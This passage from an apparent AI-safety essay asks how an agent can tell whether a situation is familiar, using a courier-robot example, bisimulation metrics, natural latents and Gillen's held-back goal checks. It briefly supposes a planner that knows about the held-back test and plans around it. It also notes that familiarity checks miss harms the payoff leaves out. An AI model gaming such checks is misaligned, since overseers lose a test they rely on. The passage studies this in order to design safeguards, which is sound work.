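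When acts affect later states, or the weather changes over time, equal payoffs today aren't enough to justify merging two states. Bisimulation, a strict form of state abstraction, merges two states only if every act has the same payoff in both and leads to each merged cell with the same probability. One can find the cells by grouping states with equal payoffs, then splitting any group whose members have different chances of moving to some other group, until no group needs splitting. For example, suppose each road has the same payoff in cold rain as in warm rain, but cold rain brings ice the next morning 30% of the time and warm rain never does. A courier that plans two days ahead has to treat them as separate states.

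Exact equality is rare, so a useful version measures how different two states are:

d(s, t) = max over acts a of [ |u(a, s) − u(a, t)| + γ W(a, s, t) ].

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives less weight to the future, and W is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of next states, using d itself to measure how far probability has to move. If we look only at today's payoffs, the distance is 2 between dry and rain, 8 between rain and ice, and 10 between dry and ice. The result doesn't change if the courier measures visibility in metres instead of kilometres, or records percentiles instead of temperatures. The distances in the earlier sections all needed a metric chosen in advance to have this advantage.

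The main objection is that the method needs payoffs for the states of the new model, and in the crisis that de Blanc described, the agent's utility function may be undefined for those states. "Stay close to past experience" was attractive because it seemed to make sense even then. The agent can't compute the cells until it can assign a payoff to every new state, which is the harder problem.

A further difficulty arises when familiarity is meant to guard against mistakes in the payoffs. Suppose the courier's payoff counts only parcels. Mornings with children on the hill road then go into the same cell as mornings without them, so a plan to drive there just as school starts looks familiar. The safeguard doesn't protect against the harm that the payoff function leaves out. A quantilizer can limit harms its designers forgot only because its reference distribution doesn't depend on which harms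 they considered.

### Using concepts that other learners would share

A description would be less arbitrary if every competent learner arrived at it, or could at least translate it into its own terms. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with this property a natural latent. Two parts of the observable world are independent once the variable's value is known (mediation), and either part alone determines that value (redundancy).

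The central theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. Information can pass between the two parts only through the mediating variable, so that variable must contain whatever both parts reveal. Two natural latents over the same parts therefore determine each other. If two agents each find one, their variables differ only in how the values are labelled.

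Suppose the courier has one camera at the foot of the hill and another at the top. Either camera alone shows whether the road is icy, and once we know that, the remaining details of the two images are independent. This makes "icy or not" a natural latent. Any model that explains why the cameras always agree about ice must separate ice from rain, which a model with only the heading "wet" doesn't do. Two couriers that count by their natural latents will therefore find the same number of precedents. Their densities may still differ, because one courier may record temperatures and the other percentiles.

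An exact natural latent exists only if some exact constraint links the two parts and they are independent given its value. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the more common approximate case with Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips of the same coin. The two results usually agree, but not always if the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, where a bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin flip. By the theorem, the coin's bias then determines the result to within about 0.12 bits.

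A translation with an average error of 0.12 bits could lose a rare event altogether, because the uncertainty about whether an event with a probability of 1.6% happens is also about 0.12 bits. For an agent that follows maximin, such an event might be the one that matters most.

The theorem requires the agents to agree in their predictions about the two parts. They are most likely to agree where both have plenty of experience, and least likely in new situations, where the courier needs a verdict. Someone must also choose the parts, and that choice affects what the parts share. Two places on the same morning share the weather, while two mornings a few weeks apart may share only the season. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same effect in systems that change step by step, where the natural latent is whatever persists for a chosen number of steps.

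Some evidence suggests that different learners form similar concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that small children learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have likely meanings in mind. They also cite work suggesting that different neural networks converge on similar internal representations. But an advanced AI system may differ from us more than these learners differ from one another. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth attributes to the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky the view that such a system's concepts would be fundamentally alien. On this view, human concepts might have no faithful translation into the system's terms, or only one too long to use. Wentworth doesn't expect this, but gives it a probability of about 10–20%.

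The first person to reply to his post, apparently Yudkowsky, accepts that an AI system might well have a concept of electrons, but expects larger differences for concepts that depend on the thinker as well as the environment. "Easy to understand" is one example, since a system that makes no effort may have no notion of ease.

By this standard, familiarity is a poor candidate for a shared concept. Whether an icy morning is familiar depends not only on the ice but also on what the courier has logged and can tell apart, so two agents could agree completely about ice and still disagree about whether it is familiar. Others in the discussion reply that a system that predicts people well will need to model how they think, and could then work out what they find familiar, much as we could learn what an alien species finds easy. But the designers would still have to make the system use people's standard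 of familiarity instead of its own.

### Requiring agreement across several descriptions

If no single description is clearly right, the agent could use several and act only when they agree. Jeremy Gillen's 2025 scheme, the one with redundant checks on a coffee-fetching robot, applies this idea to goals. It uses several specifications of a goal, which cover the outcome, the plan and the later consequences at different levels of abstraction. Designers give most of them to the planner and hold back the rest. In his example of copying a strawberry, they hold back three of nine. If the finished plan also satisfies those three, it has passed a test that the planner did not optimise for, like a classifier that does well on images left out of its training.

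The scheme is appealing for an agent whose world model may change, because the checks on energy and water may still work even if the new model contains no kettles. But the test loses its value if designers keep adjusting the goal until a plan passes, or if the planner knows about the test and plans around it. Gillen addresses the second problem by making the goal conditional, so that the agent pursues the goal if it is correctly specified and otherwise shuts down. The agent should then want an accurate result, as a patient wants an accurate medical test before deciding on treatment.

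Another objection is that checks based on what people expect will also reject good plans that nobody expected. Gillen replies that designers should hold back for these checks only things they actually want, such as a quiet kitchen. People usually want a plan to resemble past plans only because unfamiliar plans may be harmful, so this reply doesn't work for familiarity.

Suppose the courier sets out only if the morning is familiar under every description on a list. Adding a description can make a familiar morning unfamiliar, but never the reverse. If each description wrongly flags 5% of ordinary mornings as unfamiliar, and the errors are independent, 60% of ordinary mornings pass ten descriptions, 8% pass fifty and 0.6% pass a hundred. In practice the errors would overlap, so the share that passes would fall more slowly. But for any morning that doesn't exactly repeat a logged one, some description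 puts that morning in one cell and everything else in another. If the list includes every possible description, all such mornings are therefore unfamiliar.

Counting a morning as familiar if any one description makes it familiar has the opposite result, because a description with a single cell makes every morning familiar. A majority vote is no better, because if each way of dividing the states into two cells counts as one vote, all mornings whose states aren't in the log get the same number of votes. The same reasoning underlies Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem, which says that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is.

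Checks under two descriptions can also agree and still miss a real change. The log with 20 Monday trips has no icy trips on Mondays and 4 on other days. A new timetable keeps the shares of Mondays and of icy trips the same but puts all the icy trips on Mondays. Checks by weekday and by weather both show no change, because all their density ratios are 1. A check that combines weekday and weather shows that icy Mondays have gone from 0% to 4% of all trips. But when one description refines another, a limit on the largest ratio or the KL divergence needs to be checked only in the finer one, because merging states can't raise either number.

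If an agent using maximin requires an option to be best in every model, it may have nothing to choose. When the courier listed average payoffs, it chose the hill road with two states, the valley road with three and the hill road with four, so neither road is best in all three models. It could instead give each road its lowest payoff in any of the models. The hill road then gets 0 and the valley road −2, the same result as using the four-state model alone. If one model on the list includes a way to lose the robot on every road, all the roads tie.

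A short list of descriptions can still be useful. The courier could keep false alarms under 5% by dividing that 5% among its descriptions. With a log of 100 mornings, the strictest possible alarm goes off only if today looks stranger than all of them, which has at most a 1 in 101 chance of happening on an ordinary morning. The courier can therefore use five descriptions, but a sixth would push the total over 5% unless some of the false alarms overlap. To avoid this limit, the courier could combine the scores from all its descriptions and compare today's total with the totals for the logged mornings. False alarms would then stay under 5% however many descriptions it used. But with enough descriptions, every morning looks strange in some of them, so whether a real change stands out depends on how much weight the courier gives to each.
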